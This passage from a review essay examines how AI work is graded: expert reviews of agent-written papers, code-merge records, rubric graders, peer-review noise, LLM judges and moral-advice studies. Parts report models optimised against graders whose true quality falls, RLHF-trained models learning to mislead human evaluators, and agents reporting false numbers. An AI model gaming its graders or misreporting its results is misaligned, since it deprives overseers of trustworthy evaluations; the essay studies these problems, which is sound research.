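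The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments, which gives some evidence about automated graders. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds. It raised many of the faults that the researchers later raised, but it listed them among a lot of minor complaints without conveying which were fatal, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the results don't show whether the agents' own reviewer would have recognised a good one. *Into the Unknown* left the same question open about its grader.

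### How far two papers go

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so these reviews were not blind. They had also spent months on their own approaches, and they are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this because blind conference review has other faults. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that get in. People who have worked on a question for months can judge an answer in more depth, but there are few of them and they are hard to blind.

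Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If agents could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions, they would still fail on both of these a quarter of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's software, and saw most of the same failings. That makes it less likely that the failings came from one model or its software, but the sample is still only two questions. The team also discloses that some members had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else.

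The evidence about what went wrong is better, and a reader who distrusts the scores can still weigh it. Anyone can check that both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, and other specialists can assess whether a few failed signals support a general claim.

The study also has no equivalent of METR's 47 human patches. The original authors had months and far more computing time, so the rejections show that the agents' papers fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not that they were worse than what a researcher could produce in six days. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by giving a doctoral student the same question, budget and deadline, having someone rewrite both papers in a common style, and sending them to the reviewers without names. If the reviewers rejected the student's paper as firmly as the agent's, the short deadline would explain much of the result.

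## Records of real decisions: merges, acceptances, prizes and votes

Asking practitioners to judge work for a study is slow and expensive, which is why METR had verdicts from only four maintainers and Kirgis and colleagues had reviews of only two papers. But practitioners make similar decisions every day, and many of these are publicly recorded. Conferences accept papers, examiners grant patents, editors choose stories for a homepage and maintainers merge code. These records cover millions of cases and show what people chose when the result affected them, which may differ from what they would tell a researcher.

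The drawback is that nobody made these decisions to measure quality. The record shows only that a conference accepted a paper, which it may have done because the paper was good, because its topic was in fashion, because a reviewer recognised a famous laboratory's work, or because the paper happened to go to three generous reviewers.

### Three models of the same decisions

For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts from software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, along with 317 million judgements of them. The Stanford-led team set 42 prediction tasks, each based on one kind of decision. In some, a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each item, as when a conference accepts a paper or a television programme cuts a sketch. In others, experts pick a few winners from a pool, or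 a community votes through signals such as upvotes and citations.

The 317 million figure is a poor guide to how much expert judgement the data contain, because about 219 million of the judgements are people's reactions to news organisations' tweets and another 76 million are upvotes on jokes. But the researchers analysed each task separately, so the tweets and jokes did not outweigh the patents and papers.

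For each task they trained three models to predict the decision from the text:

1. The first uses only the results of computer programs. For a proposed code change, a program can check whether failing tests now pass and whether any others have broken.
2. The second adds written criteria, which a language model scores. For the same code change, these include whether the message explains what changed and why, and whether the change has a single purpose.
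3. The full model learns from the texts themselves and the decisions people made about them, usually with the criteria scores attached.

The researchers measured each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Subtracting one model's AUC from another's gives the two gaps:

verifiability gap = AUC(programs and criteria) − AUC(programs)

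articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

To compare tasks, they also calculated the share of the full model's predictive power that the programs and criteria capture:

share captured = (AUC(programs and criteria) − 0.5) / (AUC(full model) − 0.5)

One task is to predict which short stories Reddit readers will upvote. Programs and criteria reach 0.665 and the full model reaches 0.792, so the articulability gap is 0.127. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, programs and criteria capture 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of the full model's performance. The full model still misranks about one pair in five, so the 57% is a share of what this model can predict, and readers may care about other things it misses.

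### Estimating the criteria not yet found

A gap might only mean that nobody searched hard enough for criteria. The researchers used four automated search methods, one of which prompts a language model to identify what distinguishes successful texts from unsuccessful ones. They then estimated what further searching would add, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If a new search finds mostly criteria that earlier searches had already found, there are probably few left to find.

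Suppose the latest round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of the criteria it proposed were new. If each later round adds μ times as much as the one before, all the future rounds together add:

Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + … = Gμ / (1 − μ)

If the gain is 0.01 and one in five proposals is new, the rest of the search would add only 0.0025. In the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. The researchers tested the formula by cutting completed searches short at 30 points, and the next rounds never added more than the estimate.

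The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, so a rare but decisive criterion could make it inaccurate. It also covers only criteria that these search methods would eventually find. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and each list of criteria had to apply to every text in its task, but FrontierCode's maintainers wrote separate criteria for each code change. A maintainer who knows that a project routes all its warnings through one function can make that a criterion, while a search for what makes code changes acceptable in general would probably never find it.

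The gap would also be too large if the full model had learned shortcuts, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues looked for such shortcuts and corrected for them, which lowered the full model's AUC in the story task from 0.79 towards an estimated limit of 0.73. They conclude that criteria miss 34% to 43% of the shared preference in this task. Combining the two estimated limits, 0.668 and 0.73, would reduce the missing share to 27%. The gap remains, but its size depends heavily on what counts as a shortcut.

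### How much the criteria capture

Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. But the share they missed varied between individual tasks, from 8% to 28% in software and from 8% to 26% in mathematics. A company that wanted to grade one kind of code change by rubric would therefore need the figure for that kind.

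Criteria worked better for humour than the researchers expected. On Reddit's jokes, criteria such as whether the joke misdirects the listener captured about 85%. Across the humour tasks, programs accounted for only about a third of what the criteria captured. People can apparently explain what makes a joke good well enough for a language model to recognise one, but not precisely enough to write a program that does the same.

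How much of a decision the criteria capture depends on who decides as well as on the field. Criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about paper prizes, 61% for acceptances and 58% for citations. In fiction, they captured everything the full model could predict about experts' best-of lists, but only 57% for readers' upvotes. Across 28 tasks, the gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46). The researchers see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds jointly and keeps revising.

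Popularity may explain part of this result. People cite papers that others cite and upvote posts that are already near the top, so each citation or vote partly reflects earlier ones. The researchers controlled for topic, venue, year and dozens of other influences on citations, but the 28 tasks still differ in many ways besides the number of judges. Having 3, 30 and 300 people judge the same texts would isolate the effect of the number of judges.

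To find out what the criteria were missing, two people read 50 texts per task that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist near the end, or a new idea. These qualities can all be named, so the difficulty is not always a lack of words. Anyone can put "novel" in a rubric, but a grader who reads one paper at a time cannot tell whether a hundred others contain the same idea. The full model had trained on thousands of texts from the same source. A grader with access to earlier work might therefore detect some of what now counts as inarticulable. However, the researchers recovered little of the missing part when they tried to name it themselves.

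### What follows if a grader uses only the criteria

Both kinds of model chose from groups of human-written texts, such as several answers to one question, where people had chosen some and passed over others. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model's first choice was more often one that people had chosen than the other model's was. The difference was largest for citations. When the two models picked different papers and one of them was highly cited, the full model had picked it 4.4 times as often as the other model had. For papers singled out as conference highlights, the ratio was only 1.3 to 1.

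They also tested the effect of selecting machine-written text by written criteria. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 responses in various styles, and the criteria model and the full model ranked these together with some human-written ones. The full model's top-ranked response was on average at the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response reached only the 60th percentile of the full model's. The researchers conclude that selecting for written criteria loses unwritten preferences, while selecting with the full model keeps more of what the criteria reward.

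Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favoured escalation and payoff, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and voice. For one prompt, about a necromancer, the criteria model favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue.

No human readers ranked these generated texts, so readers might have agreed with the criteria model. Some asymmetry also follows from the design, because the full model can use the criteria scores but the criteria model cannot use what the full model learned. The result gives a reason to expect that training on rubrics would erode unwritten preferences, but the researchers did not train a language model on either score, so nobody has yet observed this in the study's setting. The comparison on human-written texts is stronger evidence because it uses choices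 that people made.

Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap reflects tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds. They inferred this explanation by elimination, after better instructions, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria failed to close the gap. A model that predicts which papers win prizes may have learned something quite different from what the prize committee knows.

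Predicting a choice is also different from judging whether the work is correct. On Math Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Automated checks of correctness barely predicted the accepted answer, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while written criteria such as a brief and clear argument reached about 0.65. Perhaps most of the answers were correct and askers chose on clarity, or perhaps the checks were poor. In either case, a grader trained on these acceptances would learn much more about what satisfies askers than about whether a proof is valid.

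### When a model states what experts know

The Stanford study treats what criteria leave out as a limit on graders. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that limit by having a model put experts' unstated knowledge into words. They used real online mathematics lessons in which a child aged roughly six to eleven makes a mistake and the tutor has to reply. In an earlier project, researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say and turned the interviews into a three-step guide. Cho's team gave 320 lessons, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write its own guide to how the experts think.

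GPT-4o then wrote replies to new mistakes using one guide or the other. On a scale from 0 to 10, replies based on its own guide scored 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. In a second study, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies with one of several guides or no guide. Those who had the model's guide came 0.52 points closer to the experts than those who had the experts' guide.

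GPT-4o wrote the guide, wrote the replies in the first study and graded the replies in both studies, so its grades may favor replies that follow its own advice. To check for this, the researchers had xAI's Grok regrade everything and repeated the first study with two Claude models in every role. The main pattern held. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated 40 of the replies without knowing where they came from. Their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall. For usefulness, the quality that matters most to a child who is stuck, the correlation was only 0.54.

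Among the novices, the advantage of the model's guide over the experts' guide came from replies that sounded more caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant, and nobody measured whether any child learned more. The second step of the model's guide tells the tutor to acknowledge the student's effort, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one of ten possible strategies. So the model may have emphasized something the experts had already said rather than uncovered something they could not say. General tips from a college's tutoring website, which had no connection to these experts, produced replies that scored about as well overall as those from the model's guide, though the model's guide scored higher on usefulness.

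Cho and colleagues give a good reason to think that a rubric could capture more than an expert's first attempt does. A model that has analyzed hundreds of the expert's decisions may suggest useful additions, and the expert can then say which are right.

### When two committees review the same papers

However good the criteria, they cannot predict a decision that depended on luck. The two NeurIPS experiments, each covering about a tenth of the submissions, give an idea of how much luck there is. The committees disagreed on about 26% of those papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. That may sound tolerable, but most submissions fail, so the disagreements concern a large part of the list of accepted papers. Suppose each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 24:

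| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 12 | 12 |
| Committee A rejects | 12 | 64 |

One committee rejects half of the papers that the other accepts. The two committees agree on 76 papers, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.34, close to the figure for physicians grading HealthBench replies.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme in 2014, returned to the experiment in *Inconsistency in conference peer review* (2021). They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, scores did not correlate with later citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores correlated with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention as well as merit,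 so these results are only partial evidence about quality.

Given these results, an automated reviewer that agreed with a committee's decisions much more often than a second committee does would be suspect, since it might have found out who wrote the papers or seen the decisions in its training data. A better target is the average verdict of several committees, which depends less on luck, but very few papers have been judged by more than one. Luck does not explain the Stanford gap, because it makes decisions harder for all three models to predict, and the gap is a difference between what they can predict.

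### AI-written papers in peer review

In 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, submitted three papers written entirely by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it, as it had arranged with the organisers beforehand. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

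This shows that an AI system could write a paper that satisfied reviewers who did not know its origin. The standard was modest, because workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference. Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Its staff had also chosen the three from a larger number that the system produced.

An acceptance says little about how often a system succeeds unless its makers report every attempt. Suppose reviewers accept a certain kind of weak paper 15% of the time. A company that submits ten of them has this chance of getting at least one accepted:

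1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

If the company announces only the success, a reader cannot distinguish a system that usually writes acceptable papers from one that was lucky once.

Acceptance also doesn't establish that the findings are true. Reviewers usually read the paper and rarely rerun the experiments. *Into the Unknown* checked agents' records and found false numbers, most of which a reviewer with only the paper could not have noticed. Conferences have relied partly on authors' fear of losing their reputations to discourage invented results. A program has no reputation to lose, so reviewers of its papers need either the logs or a named person who answers for the papers.

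### What a merge records

Software has the richest record of practitioners' decisions on AI work, because coding agents have submitted hundreds of thousands of changes to public projects. Studies of these submissions mostly use the same collection, AIDev, so they tend to share its gaps, and their data end in 2025. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) had merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent submissions. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Cognition's Devin, and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot.

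Those rates partly reflect who merges the request, so they aren't simply a ranking of the agents. A developer who uses Codex typically opens the request from her own account and can often merge it herself. Devin and Copilot open requests from their own accounts, and someone else has to accept them. Among the agents' speed improvements in *Merged, Not Measured*, the developer who opened the request also merged it in 81% of Codex's merged cases. For Copilot and Devin, someone else merged the change in every case with a record of who merged it.

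Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found the same pattern in 40,214 submissions. Among merged submissions, the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5% of agent cases and 57.6% of human ones. In their statistical models of which submissions were merged, facts about the submitter, including whether the same account did the merging, accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human work and 76% for agents' work. The size of the change and the number of commits accounted for about 4% in each case. The code could matter more than these shares suggest, because a developer who can merge her own work may discard bad attempts before submitting them, and the data would not include those attempts.

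*Merged, Not Measured* compares 1,059 agent submissions, nearly all by Devin, with 953 human submissions to the same five projects in the first half of 2025.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved the change | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among approved changes | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among changes without approval | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

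People's work was merged twice as often as the agents' work, but much of that difference comes from people merging their own changes without anyone else's approval. If we count only merges by somebody else, the agents did about as well as people. Agents still got approval less often. Their code may have been worse, or maintainers may have trusted them less. METR's maintainers also accepted AI patches less often, even though they were not told which patches came from AI, so trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

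Approval can depend on whose name is on the change, though. In crewAI, one of the five projects, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, fed duplicate results to a language model. An automated review appeared under a maintainer's name, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request eight days later for lack of activity. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

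Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests from AI agents and found a clear fault by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already fixed the problem, and for 33.1% the records showed no reason. A grader trained to predict rejection from such records would learn to penalise many changes in which nobody had found a fault.

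Some merges involve no visible scrutiny. Of 364 merged submissions that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. In 15.4%, a reviewer's comments or edits had improved the work before it was merged. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, merged a Codex change four minutes after opening it. It was meant to save the results of a slow calculation so that zooming would not repeat it. The new code checks whether it has already saved results for the current recording, but it never records which recording they belong to, so it repeats the calculation every time.

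## Experiments that vary who or what does the grading

A merge record shows what one maintainer decided, but not whether someone else would have decided differently. Researchers can find out by having practitioners, lay people and language models grade the same work.

### Experts, lay people and models mark the same advice

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions each for dietetics and clinical psychology, on subjects such as food allergies and anxiety, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists judged which answer was better overall. GPT-4 compared the same pairs of answers, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, then compared them too.

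| Who was compared with whom | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Chance agreement would be 50%, so GPT-4 agreed with the experts not far above chance, and with the lay people much more often. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because companies tune their models mainly on lay people's ratings. The sample is small, though. All of GPT-4's figures are multiples of 4%, so they are probably counts out of 25, which would mean that telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result on only one question in each field. The paper reports a highly significant difference between lay people and experts (p < 0.0001), but 25 questions alone could not produce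 that result. The test probably counted each rater's choices separately, although all the raters judged the same questions.

The reasons people and GPT-4 gave for their choices are more informative. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes did not explain the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such harms and instead repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers a client could understand. One psychologist pointed out that too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

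Judges have trouble detecting omissions, because this requires knowledge of what the answer should have included. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could separate complete medical answers from incomplete ones, using clinicians' annotations as the standard. With three kinds of rubric, from a general rating scale to a checklist, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with such a judge, a hospital would have to send more than 90% of all answers to a doctor, about as many as if it chose them at random.

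Patients can also differ from doctors about accuracy. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, both groups rated the same answers about inflammatory bowel disease, some by doctors and some by ChatGPT. Both thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. But physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients gave ChatGPT a slight edge. A clinic that surveyed only its patients would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. (The physicians may have been partial to answers that sounded like their own, but they were better able to check the facts.)

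Less experienced judges may be able to choose the better of two answers but not identify what is wrong with the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compared physicians' advice about medicines with a chatbot's. All three preferred the physicians' advice at least 97% of the time, but they disagreed about which answers contained factual errors.

| Evaluator | Errors found in physicians' answers | Errors found in chatbot's answers |
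|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| Advanced | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Expert | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The evaluators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.943 for preferences and 0.486 for errors. The beginner could have replaced the expert in choosing between these two sources, but not in deciding which answers were safe to send. The advanced evaluator found fewer errors than the beginner, so some of the difference probably reflects how strict each person was.

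Many studies that recruit both groups cannot make this comparison. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people read the same answers to 30 medical questions, but only the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm. The lay people rated ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice, so their ratings cannot show whether a lay reader would have noticed a dangerous mistake.

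### Moral advice

Moral advice is the hardest case, because there is no agreed answer key and people dispute who the practitioners are. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

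These ratings measured how the advice struck its readers. A reader may call advice correct because it is well argued, because it matches her own opinion, or because she likes the prose, and her rating doesn't show which. Majorities have also been wrong about morality. In a society that accepted slavery, most readers might have given high marks to advice to return someone who had escaped. According to Scientific American, an early version of the paper claimed that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings support only the narrower claim in the published title, which is about perceived expertise.

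Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, had people with more relevant training judge the advice. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers. They also gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, which reduced differences in style. Without knowing who had written what, lay people chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3% and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%.

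Only the lay people's preference was statistically significant. The panel's figure comes from 11 people, and its confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the panel could have strongly preferred either Appiah or GPT-4. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the advice was of expert quality, but failing to find a difference with so few experts is weak evidence that there is none. They also acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and the writing together.

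The choice of dilemmas can matter as much as the choice of judges. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked 590 lay people to compare moral reasoning by six models with reasoning by non-philosophers. In an experiment with 12 published dilemmas, every model did at least as well as the non-philosophers on all five questions, which covered skills such as spotting the morally relevant facts and weighing them. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in spotting relevant facts, equivalent to being chosen over the human answer about 58% of the time. The lay judges were not very consistent. On average, 72% of them agreed with the majority choice on an item, compared with a little over 60% if they had chosen by coin toss.

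Published dilemmas usually contain only the facts that matter, so Kilov and colleagues wrote new ones that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The new dilemmas are closer to real requests, because someone who asks for advice about a colleague's drinking rarely knows which details are important.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

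Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most tests of moral reasoning measure the wrong thing. These tests check whether a model's values resemble people's, which amounts to predicting how a population would answer a moral question. They neglect the ability to apply a principle to a case, which involves picking out the relevant facts, choosing a principle that covers them and deriving a judgement from it.

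A model could care about harm without being able to work out what a moral theory requires, or the reverse. A questionnaire might show that a model cares about harm, but utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all care about harm and reason differently. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means however much harm that prevents, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. The questionnaire therefore cannot show whether the model can work out what any of these theories requires.

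The proposal by Kierans and colleagues would let a grader mark an argument without settling which moral theory is true. Philosophers who reject utilitarianism can still agree that someone has misapplied it. However, a person with a real dilemma usually wants to know what to do, and a valid derivation from a mistaken theory could lead to terrible advice. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that no shared dataset links each theory to its principles and their correct use.

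*MoReBench* (2025) is the most ambitious attempt to grade moral reasoning with rubrics. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. The criteria cover, for example, whether the reasoning identifies who is affected and explains how it weighs competing considerations. When two experts marked models' answers on the same criteria, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75, much higher than the figures for physicians on HealthBench. The automated grader's balanced F1 was at least 0.76 for each model and type of dilemma tested.

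The designers also checked that the rubrics did not favour one verdict. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. This is good evidence that philosophers can agree on whether reasoning contains certain things while disagreeing about what to do. But a criterion that is easy to mark may not matter much. For example, a model could list every relevant consideration and then give advice that ignored them.

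The wording of such criteria can greatly affect scores. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. For *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find and rewrite criteria that seemed too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to check the changes. This changed 44% of the criteria in the benchmark's public half. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, with no change to their answers.

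Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores understated models' ability at moral reasoning. They also had models write rubrics, and those from leading models contained 84% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' rubrics. The models could evidently identify many considerations that they had left out of their answers. But someone seeking advice needs those considerations in the answer, and leaving out an important one may be a failure of judgement.

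Rewriting the criteria may also have removed part of what the philosophers cared about. Zhu and Lazar observe that the human criteria often contain extra conditions, such as requiring an answer to explain how a consideration affects the conclusion, not just mention it. Some of these conditions were probably arbitrary, but others may have distinguished thoughtful answers from lists of considerations. Because models proposed and checked all the changes, the experiment cannot show which conditions were arbitrary. The researchers could ask philosophers to mark the same answers without a rubric and see whether the old or the new scores better predict those marks.

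Neither set of criteria distinguishes well between large and small models. Under the original criteria, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 72.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2; under the new ones, they scored 89.5 and 89.9. Small models may be as good at this kind of analysis, or the rubrics may mostly reward mentioning the usual points. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it.

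### What sways graders apart from substance

Rubrics tend to reward long answers, and comparisons between answers can too. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Yann Dubois and colleagues used an automated judge to compare a GPT-4 model with itself. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its ordinary answers when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be wordy. They then used a statistical model to estimate the win rates if the answers had been equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%.

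*MoReBench* uses a cruder correction. It multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides by the average length of its answers in characters. Suppose one model scores 70 with answers of 2,000 characters and another scores 50 with answers of 1,000. The corrected scores are 35 and 50, so the order reverses. Kierans and colleagues object that this rewards models for hiding their reasoning. Correcting for length also assumes that extra length is worthless, but a doctor may need another paragraph to explain when a patient should go to hospital.

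A warm tone has a large effect on ratings too. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that pooled several studies, found that raters scored AI answers about one standard deviation higher than physicians' for empathy. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI answer would score higher on empathy than about 84% of physicians' answers. Empathy is part of good care, so favoring these answers is not simply a bias, but a warm tone can hide other faults. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, another review, notes that answers rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

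Style may also explain some of the results on moral advice. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that American adults rated the moral reasoning in GPT-4's answers above that in undergraduates' answers on almost every dimension. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to writing style. Style can affect fact-checking too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Tom Hosking and colleagues, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in text that sounded more assertive.

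Researchers can control for style by having one writer or model rewrite all the answers in the same style before grading, as long as someone checks that the content hasn't changed. Asking graders to rate accuracy and tone separately helps less, because their impression of one may affect their rating of the other.

Judges' beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect how they grade it. In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed lay people advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, with or without labels. Participants chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time when they knew the source and 53.7% when they did not. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot answers that they believed a physician had written.

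Researchers usually hide the source of a response from graders as a control, but practitioners can often guess it. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated unlabeled diabetes advice and then said who they thought had written it. They were right in 697 of 864 ratings (80.7%). One clinician did no better than chance, but the other five were right at least 82% of the time when they guessed. A study that hides the source but doesn't ask graders to identify it cannot show that they were blind to it.

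Automated judges can favour their own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that, compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a tester needs practitioners' verdicts on the same answers to tell whether the preference is favouritism. Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't correct for mistakes that models share.

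### Training a model against its grader

These weaknesses matter more when a company trains a model to get high scores. A grader that gives long answers slightly higher scores may rank today's models fairly well, but training will push a model toward whatever the grader rewards, including length.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) as the true standard, and trained smaller ones to imitate its verdicts. They then optimised a language model to please a small one. The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they selected the best of many answers instead of training the language model, the true score followed this curve:

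true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly errors in the small model begin to matter. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. The decline came later when the small model was larger or had more data. But the true standard was also a model, so the experiment cannot show how soon doctors or maintainers would notice a decline.

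In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues checked human evaluators' judgments against known correct answers. They trained models on human preferences for two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. After training, evaluators who had a few minutes per answer approved more of the models' work, but the models were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. The models' arguments had become more convincing and their code harder to check.

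These experiments show that a score can rise without a matching improvement. But they used older models, and neither had practitioners rate the same outputs as training went on, so the size of the effect in medicine or law is unknown. A company that trains on a medical rubric could measure it by saving the model at several stages, having each version answer the same questions, and asking clinicians to mark the answers in random order without the rubric. If the rubric score rose by 20 points but the clinicians' marks stopped rising after the first five of those points, the company would know when to stop training or change the rubric.

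### Reference answers, critiques and debate

An outside grader may judge better with a correct answer to compare against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested GPT-4's grading on 20 mathematics comparisons where it was prone to error. GPT-4 failed on 14 with ordinary instructions, but on only 3 when it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference. An expert's answer could help more, but in work with many good solutions it may lead a grader to penalise a sound alternative.

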